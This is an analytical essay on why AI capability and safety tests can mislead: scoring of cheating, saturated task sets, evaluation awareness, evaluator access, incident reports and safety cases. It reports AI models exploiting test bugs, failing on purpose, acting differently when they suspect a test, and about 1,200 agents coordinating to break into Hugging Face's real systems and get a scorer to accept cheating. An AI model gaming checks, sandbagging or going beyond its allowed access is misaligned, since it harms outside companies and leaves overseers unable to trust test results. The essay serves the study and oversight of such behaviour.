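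A capability test can make a dangerous model look safe if it rejects correct answers, or make a model look dangerous because the model memorized leaked answers. A score affected by both problems may still look plausible.

### What counts as a success?

METR's time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* introduced, is the length of task that a model completes half the time. "Length" means how long the task takes a skilled person, not how long the AI works. METR pays experienced specialists to do most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The curve has the form

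*p*(*t*) = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

Here *p* is a model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, *h* is the horizon, and *b* sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. With a horizon of two hours and a *b* of 1, a model would succeed at 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

The curve averages over very different tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

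When METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's capabilities in June 2026, the result depended on how METR treated cheating. The model exploited bugs in the test software or broke the rules of a task more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same harness.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
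| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | not reported |

How testers count cheating can greatly change a model's score. Suppose a model makes six attempts at a long task, cheats on four, succeeds honestly on one and fails on one. Its success rate is 17% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the tester discards those attempts and 83% if cheating counts as success. Long tasks have the most influence on a high time-horizon estimate, and discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of them.

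METR considers none of the three figures robust. It usually counts cheating as failure, which makes sense if the goal is working software. But finding hidden information in a test environment takes some of the same skill as breaking into a computer, so this rule can lower the score of a model that deserves more concern. METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't fully automate AI research, based on the long-term trend and on other test scores, which OpenAI supplied. That judgement seems reasonable, but the time horizon contributed little to it.

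### When the tasks run out

A test can't measure an ability much beyond its hardest tasks. The January 2026 version of METR's task set had 228 tasks, only 31 of which took people eight hours or longer (METR, 2026). When a model succeeds at nearly all the tasks, the fitted curve falls to 50% somewhere past the longest ones, and the assumed shape of the curve largely determines where. METR therefore called horizon estimates above 16 hours unreliable with this set. It also reports that how it analyzes the data matters more as models approach the limit. Correcting one statistical mistake in March lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% but had a smaller effect on those of earlier models.

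The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than any single horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the horizons to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could make individual horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. The check didn't test for the possible bias that METR's harder tasks had attracted stronger human testers. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, adds that equal steps on the chart aren't equally hard. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

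METR added much longer tasks in November, in an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Faisal (2026) cites press coverage of the update in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* and says that leading models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months.

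Models are improving so quickly that new tests soon become too easy. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, while GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. The test clearly distinguishes the two models, but because GPT-6.2 Astra never failed, it can't show how much harder a network that model could break into.

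### Tasks that are too tidy

Capability tests tend to use tasks that a computer can mark, and AI is better at such tasks, perhaps partly because developers can use the same automatic marking to train models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR staff found none of them useful. Results vary widely even among tasks that a computer can mark. METR (2026) found time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight than for software and research, partly because the models saw poorly.

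Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares time horizons with companies' records of their own work. In those records, AI succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after Naam adjusted OpenAI's figure for unclear or impossible requests. Horizons estimated from general test scores were 41 times longer than Google's figure and 33 times longer than OpenAI's.

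Part of the gap arises because METR's human testers are new to each task, while a company's own researchers may do familiar work up to ten times faster. Allowing for the full tenfold difference would still leave a gap of three or four times. The gap is a good reason to doubt that a long time horizon means AI can do a researcher's job. It is less reassuring about cyberattacks, where success is often as easy to check as in these tests.

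### When a model notices the test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use, or fail on purpose to hide an ability. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI for deception, worked with OpenAI to measure how often a model's written reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test. In September 2025 they reported that the rate had risen from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run.

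The size of this distortion depends on how much the model changes its behaviour. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the situations it thinks are real and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects 20.6% of tests, the measured rate of misbehaviour will be 7.9%. If it suspects 90% of them, the measured rate will be only 1%. Researchers can't simply correct for this, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

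The newest evidence suggests that the problem is getting worse. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI as saying that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, though the quote gives no figure. He says GPT-6 Astra was already highly aware, sometimes without saying so. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra never attacked the surrounding security systems in a simulation, which could therefore mean that it was better behaved than GPT-5.6 Sol or better at spotting simulations. thezvi thinks it safe to assume that, without a change of course, later Astra models will always know when they are being tested. Two models are too few to establish that, but test designers would be sensible to assume it.

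METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also catch worse tendencies. If later models misbehaved much less, METR would worry that they had learned to avoid detection. That concern is fair, but it risks making every result alarming. Evaluators need to say beforehand what would reassure them, such as access to training records that explain why the misbehaviour declined.

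### Ability, behaviour and access

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking ability when some of them broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) says the agents coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorised message board. According to Greenblatt's summary of the investigation (2026), about 1,200 agents used the board and worked together to get the test's scorer to accept cheating.

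The attack took considerable ability, but OpenAI couldn't have predicted from a high hacking score that its agents would attack a company outside the test. The attack also depended on what the agents chose to do and what they could reach. The damage fell far short of mass casualties, but agents with the same ability and behavior could do much more harm if they had access to something more important.

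Tests of behaviour can also easily miss rare behaviour. If an agent attempts something harmful in one run in 10,000, there is a 98% chance that a test of 200 runs will include no attempts. A company that runs a million agents a day would have about 100 attempts daily.

### Safety margins

A developer can allow for error by adding safeguards well before a model reaches a dangerous level. METR relied on a similar margin when it judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It had already found that further small improvements on GPT-5 were unlikely to create certain risks, and the new model appeared to be a small improvement. The model's estimated time horizon was 162 minutes, but the interval ran from 75 to 350 minutes.

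The safety margin has to cover both the error in the test and the progress made before the next test. Suppose the true horizon could be 2.3 times the measured one, and a developer tests every four months while horizons double every 3.6 months. Horizons would grow 2.16-fold between tests, so the developer should act when the measured horizon reaches about a fifth of the dangerous level (2.3 × 2.16 ≈ 5).

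A fivefold margin covers ordinary statistical error and some under-elicitation. It wouldn't cover GPT-5.6 Sol, whose highest and lowest estimates differ by a factor of 24, or a model that deliberately fails. Once a model has passed every task in a test, no margin can be applied, because the test can no longer measure how far the model is from the threshold.

### Outside evaluators

An outside evaluator can catch mistakes that a developer has missed or has reason to overlook, but how many it catches depends on its access. For its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) had access for ten business days and used five tasks. Anthropic could review and edit the summary, though METR approved the final text. An evaluation like this can reveal a large jump in ability, but METR didn't try to address the harder questions of whether the model complied with Anthropic's thresholds and how well aligned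 it was.

METR also warns against treating its GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation as formal oversight, because OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on private information. METR says OpenAI's review didn't change the conclusions.

Evaluators with deeper access can compare test scores with records of how a company trains and uses its models, which helps with evaluation awareness and atypical tasks. But they may not be able to share what they find. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could tell readers when a redaction mattered, so readers at least know where they have to take its word. Uncertainty also remains even with deep access. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR thought the true speed-up at Anthropic could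 be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

Anthropic has said it is giving six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that such access still depends on company policy. An evaluator who needs a company's cooperation has a reason not to upset it. A legal right of access, like a bank examiner's, would weaken that incentive, but it wouldn't help evaluators who use the same flawed tests as the company.

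### Incident reports

An incident report shows what a system did with real access, so it can reveal tendencies that didn't appear in any test. The Decoder describes METR's call for independent investigations into which safeguards were active, whether agents deceived people or colluded, and whether they would have gone further in other circumstances. Investigators would also look for the cause in training and assess whether the developer's planned fix addresses it. METR says a full investigation could take weeks or months, but a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner. The Hugging Face investigators had six days at OpenAI.

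Incident reports come too late to prevent the first disaster of a given kind, and they cover only what somebody noticed. A company that monitors its agents closely will find more incidents than one that hardly looks, so a low count may be a sign of poor monitoring. Punishing companies for the number of incidents they report would encourage them to monitor less.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A developer might argue that a model won't enable a major attack on a power grid because it lacks the skill. This argument assumes, among other things, that the test tasks were sound, testers brought out the model's full ability, the model didn't fail on purpose, and real attacks are no easier than the simulated ones. If each of these four assumptions has an independent 90% chance of being true,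 the chance that all four are true is only about 66%.

Writing the argument down helps reviewers find the weakest claim and see when several arguments depend on the same assumption. For example, a developer might add that the model has never attacked anything in a simulation, but this also assumes that the model didn't recognise the tests and change its behaviour. If that assumption has a 90% chance of being true, arguments that depend on it can't make the conclusion more than 90% certain, however many there are.

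A safety case can't make up for flaws in its evidence, and OpenAI acknowledges that flawed tests can misrepresent safety cases. A safety case also can't rely on a model lacking a skill once the model has it. OpenAI has rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cyberattack, so a safety case for that model has to rest on its safeguards, limited access and behaviour.
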